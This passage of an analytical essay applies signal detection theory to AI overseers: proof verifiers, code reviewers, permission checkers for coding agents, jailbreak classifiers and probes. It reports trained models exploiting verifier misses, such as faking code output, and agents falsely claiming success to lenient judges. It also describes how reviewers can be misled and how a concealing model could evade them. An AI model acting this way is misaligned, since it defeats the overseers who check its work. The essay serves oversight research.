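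A false report of a fatal flaw in a sound proof already earns nothing, so the meta-verifier can't lower its reward. The meta-verifier does reduce the reward for a false report of a minor flaw, from 0.5 to 0. If a suspected minor flaw is real with probability *p*, reporting it now earns *p* on average and giving full marks earns 1 − *p*/2, so reporting is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. Once the verifier has found enough flaws to determine the proof's score, mentioning another suspected flaw can't raise its reward but may halve it.

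The penalty also matters when a verifier rates a proof as probably flawed but can't locate the flaw. Suppose it gives a 60% chance that the proof contains a fatal flaw, but only a 30% chance that its best guess about where is right. Without the meta-verifier, failing the proof earns 0.6 on average and passing it earns 0.4. With the meta-verifier, failing it on that guess earns only 0.3, so the verifier earns more by passing a proof it rates as probably flawed. The meta-verifier can also fail to recognise a real flaw, and the verifier then loses as much reward as if it had invented one.

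It is unclear whether the trained verifier behaved this way. Its unchanged accuracy suggests that it didn't simply stop reporting flaws, but accuracy combines misses and false alarms, so a fall in one could hide a rise in the other. The improvement from 0.85 to 0.96 can't show which happened, because it was measured by the meta-verifier, whose rules would give a perfect rating to a verifier that never reported a flaw. Some of the improvement could therefore come from reporting fewer doubtful flaws.

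DeepSeek also tried to compensate for flaws the verifier failed to report. To label new proofs for training, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each proof and labelled it sound only if no run found a legitimate flaw. They also rewarded the proof-writing model for assessing its own work accurately. A model that wrote a worthless proof but correctly described its faults received a reward of 0.24, while one that claimed such a proof was perfect received zero.

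OpenAI researchers had earlier measured the trade-off between finding real flaws and inventing false ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT on people's ratings of its comments on code. They told the raters to favour accurate and comprehensive critiques that avoided nitpicks. Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also invented more. One version of CriticGPT was more cautious than ordinary ChatGPT. Its claims were more often right but its critiques were less complete, though it had also received less training. Compared with a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale, its claims were more often right and its critiques were more complete. The researchers could adjust the balance by favouring longer or shorter critiques, but they did not test which balance produced the best models because it would have cost too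 much.

### Scoring missed flaws as well

Models often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on university-level proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*. The share of flawed proofs that the models caught fell by 12 percentage points on average when their explanations also had to match the experts' findings.

Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier with 35 billion parameters, using a reward that penalized both missed and invented flaws. They could do this because experts had marked the errors in each proof, up to and including the first fatal one. A wrong verdict earned 0. Correctly judging a proof to be flawed earned 1 if the verifier found all the marked errors and invented no important ones, 0.75 if it found the main error but missed smaller ones or invented a few, and 0.5 if its reasons were mostly wrong.

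By the threshold formula, this reward slightly favours passing proofs, because the verifier always earns 1 for correctly passing a sound proof but often earns less for correctly failing a flawed one. If the expected reward for correctly failing a proof is 0.75, the verifier should fail the proof only when the probability of error is above 57%. If the expected reward is 0.5, the threshold is 67%.

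Kong and colleagues measured the verifier on 94 held-out proofs as they added each part of their method. The following table converts their results into misses and false alarms and adds *d′* and *c*.

| Stage | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48% | 24% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Reward for the verdict alone | 33% | 35% | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 28% | 34% | 1.0 | −0.1 |
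| More expert-marked proofs, mostly flawed | 20% | 43% | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Repaired proofs added | 23% | 19% | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Eight checks, any objection fails the proof | 15% | 21% | 1.9 | −0.1 |

Rewarding the verdict alone mostly made the verifier more likely to object. Rewarding the reasons as well reduced misses by another 5 points and left false alarms almost unchanged, so the penalty for invented flaws didn't make this verifier less likely to object. The evidence is weak, though, because 5 points is only two or three proofs if half the proofs were flawed.

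The choice of training examples made a larger difference. Adding more examples, most of them flawed, lowered the threshold without improving discrimination, as Yang and colleagues' analysis would predict. Kong and colleagues then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as examples of sound work. False alarms fell by more than half, misses rose only slightly, and *d′* increased more than at any other stage, possibly because a repaired proof closely resembles the flawed original, so the verifier has to learn what makes a proof wrong.

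### One objection is enough

The last row of the table uses pessimistic verification, in which a model checks a proof several times and a single objection fails it. This lowers the whole system's threshold for rejecting a proof without changing the model's reward. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that with this method results improved steadily as they added checks, while a majority vote hardly helped.

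Suppose each of nine checks has a 30% chance of spotting a flaw, independently of the others. A majority will spot it only 10% of the time, but at least one will spot it 96% of the time. False alarms add up in the same way. If each check wrongly objects to 5% of sound proofs, at least one of the nine will object to 37% of them.

Repeated checks by the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so they are far from independent. With eight independent checks, Kong and colleagues' verifier would have missed almost nothing, and its false-alarm rate would have risen from 19% to about 81%. In fact, the false-alarm rate rose only to 21%, and 15% of flawed proofs still got through. Repetition therefore adds far fewer false alarms than a calculation assuming independence suggests, but it also catches fewer flawed proofs.

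Huang and colleagues got better results by varying what each check covered. Their preferred method checks the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. On 1,000 solutions to olympiad problems, this reduced GPT-5-mini's miss rate from about 34% to 18% and raised its false-alarm rate from 8% to 15%. Most of the change came from a lower threshold for reporting an error (*c* fell from about 0.5 to 0.1), while the model's ability to tell flawed proofs from correct ones improved only slightly (*d′* rose from 1.8 to 1.9).

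Some of those apparent false alarms were correct. Huang and colleagues read 20 proofs that experts had accepted but GPT-5-mini had rejected. The model had found a serious error the experts had missed in 10 of them and a minor error in 6, and only 4 of its objections were nonsense. For the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. The review covered only this kind of disagreement, so it could correct the false-alarm rate but could not find errors that both the experts and the model had missed.

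Wrong labels also affect training, because a verifier that correctly reports a flaw in a proof the experts wrongly accepted loses its reward, just as it would for inventing one. As verifiers become better than the people who label their training data, rewarding agreement with the labels could train them not to report subtle errors.

### Which error harms the trained model more

When a verifier's verdicts serve as rewards, its errors affect what another model learns. In *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that misses then do more harm than false alarms, as long as the verifier still passes enough good work. They built a critic for agents that operate phones and computers through the screen. It picks out the key steps in an agent's attempt at a task and checks each one. A reviewer then looks for anything the checks overlooked, and a judge makes the final decision.

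In their mathematical model, each attempt either succeeds or fails, and the average push towards success is proportional to

1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate.

This expression weights both errors equally, so it can't by itself justify accepting more false alarms to reduce misses by the same amount. Li and colleagues' argument also depends on purity, the share of rewarded attempts that succeeded. When an agent rarely succeeds, even a modest miss rate means many of the rewards go to failures.

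They tested versions of the critic on 1,409 attempts, about half of them successful. These are their results as misses and false alarms:

| Version of the critic | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 15% | 12% | 74% |
| Reviewer offers suggestions | 11% | 14% | 76% |
| Reviewer hunts for faults | 6% | 18% | 76% |
| No judge, every key step must pass | 0.6% | 95% | 4% |

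The two kinds of reviewer push the agent almost equally hard, but the fault-finding one gives a larger share of its rewards to real successes. For an agent that succeeds once in ten attempts, that share would be 59%, compared with 47% for the suggesting reviewer. Li and colleagues chose the fault-finding version. The critic in the last row was so strict that it rejected nearly every success because of some imperfect step along the way.

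Training with the critic raised a small agent's success rate on a set of Android phone tasks from 45.3% to 51.3%. An agent trained with an older critic, which ran on the same model, reached 46.1%. But the older critic produced both more misses and more false alarms, so the comparison can't show which kind of error mattered.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the two kinds of error separately by adding them to a perfect verifier. They trained two small models on sums with decimals. In one experiment, the verifier rejected right answers that used a common equation format. The models stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect verifier. In other experiments, the verifier accepted any answer containing a certain word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with the perfect verifier and 64.3% when the word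 was "Certainly", but collapsed to 0.6% when the word was "python". In the "python" case, the model learned to write what looked like computer code and make up the result.

The trained model can learn to avoid answers that are wrongly rejected, but it is drawn toward those that are wrongly accepted, the attractors that Xu and colleagues described. With a verifier that accepted nearly correct sums, the miss rate was close to 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned a reward, and learning stalled. Egashira and colleagues also found that training could collapse even when the miss rate started low. Misses that the model couldn't easily exploit only slowed its learning.

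Evidence from other verifiers is mostly consistent with this. Gupta and Joshi describe a coding experiment in which the verifier's errors were random and the expression above came to 0.3 in each case. The model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false alarms, 14.6 when most were misses, and 20.8 when there were none. But they also cite a study in which lax software tests raised the training reward by 8 points with almost no effect on performance elsewhere. In another, correcting a verifier's false alarms improved the trained model's score from 51.8 to 54.5, so false alarms do harm too. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares two model verifiers for code and finds that the one that accepted more wrong programs gave poorer rewards. With only one training run for each, the comparison can't show that the misses were responsible.

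A verifier can also get worse as the model it checks improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no answer key and whose miss rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing the answers became stronger. A developer who sets the verifier's threshold at the start of training may therefore need to make it stricter later.

These results give developers a reason to prefer strict verifiers for training. A strict verifier rejects some good answers, but the developer can often replace them by sampling more. A permission checker's false alarms are harder to make up for, because each one interrupts a user.

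### Small models, mathematics and known answers

Most of these experiments used small models. Yang and colleagues used models of up to 8 billion parameters, and Egashira and colleagues used models of up to 7 billion. DeepSeek's verifier was much larger, but its results don't separate misses from false alarms. Larger models may respond differently to the same penalties, particularly if they can work out how the reward treats each kind of error.

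Mathematics also gives verifiers an easier task than many monitors face. A written proof usually contains everything a verifier needs to judge it, and most flaws are unintentional. A monitor may have to judge from an incomplete record whether a command was authorised or harmful, and the agent it watches may be trying to hide something. The work on phone and computer agents is closer to monitoring, but it covered only whether the agent had completed its task.

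These experiments differ from training monitors mainly in that the researchers knew the answers, or at least had expert labels, so they could punish misses and false alarms immediately and in every example. Developers can do this for monitors only with planted problems or expensive reviews, and a monitor trained on planted problems may learn to recognise only those kinds of problem. None of the experiments tested one-sided feedback, which punishes false alarms but leaves most misses undiscovered. DeepSeek's meta-verifier came closest because its rating ignored missed flaws, but the score part of the reward still punished the verifier for passing a flawed proof.

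## What developers report about overseers in use

Overseers in use mostly get one-sided feedback, which the training experiments did not include. Several developers have published how they balanced misses and false alarms under these conditions, and the error rates that resulted.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI has a model review every pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code. The model comments on possible bugs, and the engineer decides what to do about them. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say they put precision ahead of sensitivity, accepting somewhat more missed bugs so that engineers would trust the model's comments. In their view, defences often fail because they are so impractical that people stop using them.

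They want the reviewer to make comments that maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

C_saved is the harm that a correct comment prevents, C_verification is the cost of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the damage a wrong comment does. If we shorten these to *S*, *V* and *F*, and write *p* for the probability that the comment is correct, a comment is worth making when

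*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F* > 0,

which rearranges to

*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

This is the earlier threshold formula with one addition, the time *V* that the engineer spends on every comment, right or wrong. Here are the thresholds when *V* is 1 and *F* is 4:

| Harm prevented (*S*) | Comment if the probability of a real bug is above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never |
| 2 | 83% |
| 20 | 21% |
| 200 | 2.5% |

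The top row covers cases such as a typo in a private research notebook, which Trębacz and colleagues say may not be worth pointing out even when the comment is right. In the bottom row, the reviewer should report a possible bug even though it probably isn't there. Under the formula, the reviewer should therefore stay silent only when the harm a comment would prevent is small compared with the burden the comment imposes.

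A general preference for precision needs a further reason, which could be the risk that false alarms lead engineers to stop using the tool. Suppose each false alarm has a 1% chance of making an engineer switch off a reviewer that would otherwise have prevented another 2,000 units of harm. That adds 20 to *F*, which raises the threshold from 21% to 57% when *S* is 20, and from 2.5% to 11% when *S* is 200. On this argument, accepting a few more misses now avoids many more later, but how strong the argument is depends on how readily engineers stop using the tool.

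Developers can instruct an AI code reviewer to report only critical bugs, as many findings as possible, or something in between. Asking for fewer findings reduces false alarms but makes it miss more bugs. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important bugs but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms. Training it for code review improved it further.

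### Feedback on the comments it makes

Engineers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and over 80% of reactions to its comments are positive. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Both percentages cover only the comments the reviewer made. If it commented only on the most blatant bugs, they would probably rise, and so would the number of bugs it missed.

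The 52.7% is also a rough measure of precision, because some of the comments that engineers ignore must be correct. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said she had several times dismissed a comment on her own old code, then found after an hour's work that it was right. Even the experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to grade comments found it hard to judge them on code they didn't maintain.

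Average precision also doesn't show whether the threshold is in the right place. A reviewer with a threshold of 5% could still be right half the time overall, because many of its comments would concern obvious bugs. To check the threshold, OpenAI would need to know how often the reviewer's least certain comments are right. It could also post a random sample of the comments the reviewer would normally withhold, which would serve the same purpose as the random audits described earlier.

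Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on bugs that an earlier reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed, so a bug that both reviewers overlooked would not count as a miss. They also report, without figures, that fewer merged changes later need bug fixes. This could mean that fewer bugs are missed in review, but better code would have the same effect.

Another concern is that the same model writes and reviews code. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of those comments, 46% lead to a change, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective. But if the model overlooked the same bugs in both roles, it would not comment on them, and they could not be detected from either percentage.

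In the same post, Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite balance for training. When automated checks score a model's code during training, they try to catch as many mistakes as possible and accept an over-sensitive reward model. These checks can also use extra information about the task, so they don't have to guess what a developer intended. They argue that using one verifier for both purposes could fail at both. A model trained too hard to satisfy it might write overly cautious or stylised code. Tolerating false alarms to avoid misses during training fits the experiments in which the trained model exploited misses but could often work around false alarms.

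### When silence becomes approval

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, made a similar choice for its own code. It first tried existing AI review tools, many of which worked well but weren't flexible enough. It then used a simple prompt to ask a model to find bugs, and got many vague suggestions and imaginary errors. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the replacement, in which up to seven specialised reviewers report to a coordinating model that discards doubtful findings. The reviewers' prompts list what not to flag, including theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. The system still approves a change with a single warning and blocks changes only for serious findings.

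In its first 30 days, the system averaged about 1.2 findings per review, which Cloudflare describes as deliberately low. Engineers overrode it on 288 of 48,095 merge requests, or 0.6%. This rate is weak evidence about misses, because nobody needs to override an approval. It also understates how often engineers rejected a block, because the total includes merge requests the system didn't block. If the system had blocked 5% of merge requests, engineers would have overridden about one block in eight.

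OpenAI's formula implies that the rule against flagging unlikely risks is a mistake when the harm would be great enough. Cloudflare partly compensates by sending every change to security-sensitive files, however small, to the full set of reviewers.

More AI reviewers can now approve code as well as comment on it. GitHub gave its Copilot reviewer this ability in 2026 (Smith, 2026, *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*). InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes GreenLight, an AI reviewer that can approve changes from the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. GreenLight is modelled on a Meta system that automatically merges low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model.

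This makes a miss more harmful. *S* counts only the harm that the flag itself prevents. Suppose a bug would do 200 units of harm, but a human reviewer would later catch nine out of ten such bugs anyway. A flag from the AI reviewer is then worth only 20, and the threshold is 21%. Without the human reviewer, the flag is worth 200, and the threshold should fall to 2.5%. An AI reviewer tuned to advise people therefore flags too little to replace them. Having people review risky changes limits the problem, but the risk score used to select those changes can also miss some.

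### How auto mode checks an action

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, uses the permission checker introduced earlier. An action can get permission at one of three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without a check. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed, although auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let any code run.
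2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the checker, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve a command, or the results of commands, which might contain hostile instructions. Both stages, the quick one that errs towards blocking and the slower one that reasons, read the same material. When a block stands, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

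Anthropic measured the effect of the reasoning stage on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If 100 of every 100,000 checked actions were dangerous, then at the miss rates for real actions, the first stage alone would raise about 8,490 false alarms and miss about 7 dangerous actions per 100,000 checked. Both stages together would raise about 400 false alarms and miss about 17 dangerous actions. The reasoning stage would therefore remove about 8,090 false alarms but add about 10 misses, which is roughly 780 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. That ratio would be about 7,800 if only 10 in 100,000 actions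 were dangerous, and about 77 if 1,000 were.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much work a false alarm causes. Anthropic puts it at a single retry. If a retry takes the agent half a minute, 780 of them take six and a half hours, which is worth it to avoid losing a production database. But frequent false alarms also trigger the limit on blocks. At an 8.5% false-alarm rate, an agent would reach 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%. The first stage alone would keep stopping long tasks, which would give users a reason to switch the checks off.

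In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request, for example, hasn't authorised it to overwrite the code's shared history. A version that was given only the agent's commands missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic tried changing the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The remaining difficulty is largely in telling approved actions from unapproved ones, since a stricter threshold would also block many actions that users had approved.

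Anthropic later changed both how readily the checker blocks some actions and what information it receives. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the checker should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic has accepted more false alarms in this one category because a miss could do lasting harm. The checker is also now told such things as whether a repository is public and whether a command would destroy unsaved work, which should help it tell dangerous actions from safe ones. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, citing outside attack tests and a study in which the checker caught far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did.

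### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's equivalent reviews actions that Codex proposes to take outside its sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can edit certain files and run local commands. The reviewer, a separate Codex agent, approves or denies each request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user.

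Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, so its false-alarm rate on such requests is at most 0.9%. The rate is lower if some of the users' approvals were mistakes, and Trębacz and colleagues say that people sometimes approve commands they don't fully understand. Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, so it missed about 10%.

These rates give Auto-review a *d′* of about 3.7 and a *c* of about 0.5. Auto mode's rates on real actions give a *d′* of 3.6 and a *c* of about 0.8. The test sets differ too much to rank the two products, but both checkers flag less readily than an overseer at the midpoint would.

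That reluctance isn't evidence that the developers undervalue misses. If one checked action in 1,000 is dangerous, an overseer that discriminates as well as auto mode and treats both errors as equally harmful should have a *c* of about 1.9. On the two-bell-curve model, auto mode's threshold is right if a miss does about 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, and Auto-review's is right if a miss does about 140 times as much. A developer who thinks a miss is thousands of times worse should make either checker stricter. The right threshold also depends on the base rate, which nobody can measure well from flagged actions alone.

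According to OpenAI's documentation, organisations and individual users can customise Auto-review's policy, so the published rates describe OpenAI's version and may not apply to a customer's. Attack tests also revealed ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review isn't designed to stop a model that is hiding its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox.

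### Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers

Developers also run classifiers alongside a model to check its conversations with users and block dangerous exchanges. These classifiers guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes early versions that Anthropic trained on synthetic conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic prioritized catching attacks in the prototype, which refused far more requests than later versions did. An improved version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts not seen in training, compared with 14% without classifiers, and increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

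*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that cut refusals further. A probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity, screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier. The final score combines the scores of both classifiers. In a month of trials on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Some of those queries may have been dangerous, so the false-alarm rate could be lower.

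Anthropic set the balance between the two errors without estimating how much harm a miss would do. For most of its comparisons, it chose the threshold at which a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks succeeded. Because this fixes the false-alarm rate, any improvement in telling attacks from harmless conversations shows up as fewer misses, whereas in auto mode it showed up as fewer false alarms.

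One of these comparisons helps show whether penalizing false alarms makes overseers flag less or distinguish harmful from harmless text better. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe with a formula that heavily penalizes confident flags on harmless text, because a single flag cuts off the rest of a reply. They then reset the threshold so that every version of the probe refused 0.1% of WildChat. At that same false-alarm rate, the version trained with this formula missed fewer attacks than one with ordinary training, so its discrimination had improved. Smoothing its scores over neighbouring words reduced misses further. The penalty may not account for all of the formula's benefit, since the formula also does not require the probe to predict harm before any has appeared.

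Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did. Some users, such as biologists, may therefore see many more false alarms than the low average refusal rate suggests.

To measure misses, Anthropic paid people to attack the system and counted serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions:

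| System | Ordinary traffic refused | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Probe and classifier combined | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The newest system does better than the earliest on both measures, which suggests better discrimination, but the counts are small. Even if the newest system were as vulnerable as the earliest, there would be about a 12% chance of finding no more than one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Comparing the newest system's refusal rate with the 0.38 points in the 2025 paper also overstates the drop in refusals, because the earlier design's rate in this table is only 0.073%.

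### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reported how much weight they gave each type of error. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They wanted the probe almost never to flag ordinary users, but they could accept occasionally flagging someone who asked how a famous breach happened.

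The weights of 50 for false alarms and 5 for misses apply to rates, and harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks, so the weights don't make one false alarm ten times as important as one miss. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point adds 999 false alarms for every miss added by the same rise in the miss rate. Under these weights, one miss therefore counts as about 100 times as harmful as one false alarm. If one prompt in 100,000 is an attack, it counts as about 10,000 times as harmful.

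Kramár and colleagues had first given misses a weight of 1. They raised it to 5 after seeing very high miss rates, so they chose the weight by judging the results, without measuring the harm each error does. They published both sets of results for the probe design they selected:

| Test set | Error | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarms | 0.2% | 0.7% |
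| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 17% | 9% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Misses | 39% | 26% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks | Misses | 8% | 2% |
| Attacks that a model rewrote as stories | Misses | 70% | 42% |

On short prompts, discrimination (*d′*) is about 3.8 with either weight, while the threshold (*c*) falls from 0.9 to 0.5 when misses count for more. This matches signal detection theory, which predicts that changing the weight moves the threshold without changing discrimination. Reducing false alarms on ordinary short prompts from 0.7% to 0.2% nearly doubled the miss rate on short attacks.

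Instructions have a similar effect on language models that do the same job. Kramár and colleagues wrote eight alternative prompts for Gemini models acting as overseers, and none reduced both misses and false alarms compared with the original. Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. The probe flagged or passed the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to the language model. Unlike the reasoning stage in auto mode, the language model can flag prompts that the probe would have narrowly passed, so it can reduce misses as well as false alarms.

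### What developers' own tests can show

False-alarm rates usually rest on much better evidence than miss rates, because harmless examples are far more common than dangerous ones. Auto mode's 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 real actions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. Its 17% miss rate comes from only 52 dangerous ones, with an interval of about 9% to 30%.

Those 52 cases entered the test set because an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the checker to recognise. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on this set, so the 6.6% miss rate may be too low.

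Developers can make as many synthetic cases as they need, and OpenAI used them because its traffic contains too few dangerous actions. But the results depend on which cases they make. Auto mode missed 5.7% of the synthetic data leaks and 17% of the real cases. Auto-review stopped 99.3% of synthetic attacks that used planted instructions to steal secrets, upload data or run hostile code. When OpenAI added other categories, such as deleting or tampering with data, the figure fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer allowed most of the extra cases it missed because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that the researchers often agreed. If so, some of them weren't misses, and the labels need correcting before anyone can state the miss rate.

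A developer's test set is more useful for comparing two versions of an overseer on the same items. The reasoning stage in auto mode raised missed data leaks from about 18 to 57 out of 1,000, too large a change to be chance. Such a comparison can show whether a design choice raises or lowers each type of error, even when the cases are easier than real ones. It can't show how well the overseer will handle other kinds of attack. DeepMind's probe, tested on two kinds of attack it hadn't been trained on, missed 2% of known jailbreaks but 42% of attacks rewritten as stories.

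## Independent tests of judges and permission checkers

Outside researchers have tested similar overseers on items that the researchers labelled themselves. This lets them measure misses directly and compare models from different developers, though they usually know little about how the developers trained those models.

### Feedback on students' programs

Most of the judges that Jain and colleagues tested on feedback about 366 student programs accepted most of the invalid feedback, so they usually overestimated how much of a model's feedback was valid. The largest single error, however, was an underestimate of 17.6 percentage points.

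A majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19% of the invalid feedback, so Jain and colleagues tried a minority veto, which rejects a piece of feedback if at least four judges object. The veto caught 31% and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. Its estimates of the share of valid feedback were off by at most 2.8 percentage points for each of the six models whose feedback people had labelled.

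These estimates were good largely because the two kinds of error cancelled out. Suppose 75 of 1,000 comments are invalid. At the veto's error rates, it would pass 52 invalid comments and reject 42 valid ones, so it would report 935 valid comments instead of 925. But only 23 of its 65 rejections would be correct. The veto is therefore useful for estimating a failure rate, but much less useful for deciding which comments a student should see.

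The other remedy is a statistical correction. If a share *g* of a model's feedback is valid, and a judge accepts a share *a* of valid feedback and a share *m* of invalid feedback, it passes

*P* = *ga* + (1 − *g*)*m*.

For example, if a judge with *a* at 97% and *m* at 78% passes 95% of a model's feedback, then *g* is (0.95 − 0.78) / (0.97 − 0.78), or 89%. Jain and colleagues fitted this equation to all 14 judges and 14 models at once, using human labels for five of the models, and reduced the largest error to 1.2 points.

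The correction is sensitive to small errors when a judge discriminates poorly. In the example, a one-point change in *P* moves the estimate by about five points. Shen and colleagues reduce this problem by restricting a judge's error rates to ranges that the human-labelled items support. Jain and colleagues' version also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same whichever model wrote the feedback, which would be wrong if judges were more lenient towards their own feedback.

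### Agents that claim success

Judges also decide whether agents have completed tasks on phones and computers. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, used 1,019 agent runs to test 27 models that can read both text and screenshots. Three people labelled each run independently, and senior reviewers settled disagreements.

The judges wrongly accepted three failed runs for every successful run they wrongly rejected, and the ratio was about two to one for the strongest judges. Part of this imbalance arises because 57% of the runs failed, so even a judge with equal error rates would make 1.3 misses for each false alarm. After adjusting for this, the miss rate is about 2.3 times the false-alarm rate overall and about 1.5 times for the strongest judges.

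The next table shows six of the judges. The hard set contains 284 runs, mostly ones on which the labellers had disagreed.

| Judge | Misses | False alarms | *d′* | *c* | Misses, hard set | False alarms, hard set | *d′*, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 9% | 2.6 | 0.1 | 30% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 2.5% | 2.8 | 0.6 | 55% | 9% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 3% | 2.3 | 0.7 | 83% | 9% | 0.4 |
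| Qwen3-VL-30B | 54% | 0.2% | 2.8 | 1.5 | 98.5% | 1% | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% | 19% | 2.0 | −0.1 | 35% | 52% | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 27% | 2.0 | −0.4 | 23% | 70% | 0.2 |

Most of the 27 judges were lenient, but a few, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were strict. Sun and colleagues say that every judge's most common error is accepting an incomplete task, but this can't be true of GPT-5.2, whose rates imply about 119 false alarms and 45 misses.

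On the full set, these judges differ mainly in their thresholds. Their discrimination differs more on the hard set, where Qwen3-VL-30B accepts nearly every run, successful or not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed many more of the hard failures than Claude Opus 4.8 did, but its *d′* was no lower, so a stricter threshold might have made it about as good. These estimates are rough because the hard set has only 86 successful runs.

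Sun and colleagues think the judges are lenient because they rely on the agent's own account of its work. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while varying which screenshots the judges saw changed only 5 to 7%. A judge that relies on the text could easily accept a failed run that ends with a confident claim of success. But accuracy fell by 7.2 points without the text, so the text helps judges overall. The published averages don't show whether removing it reduced misses. Changing only the agent's closing claim would test the explanation more directly.

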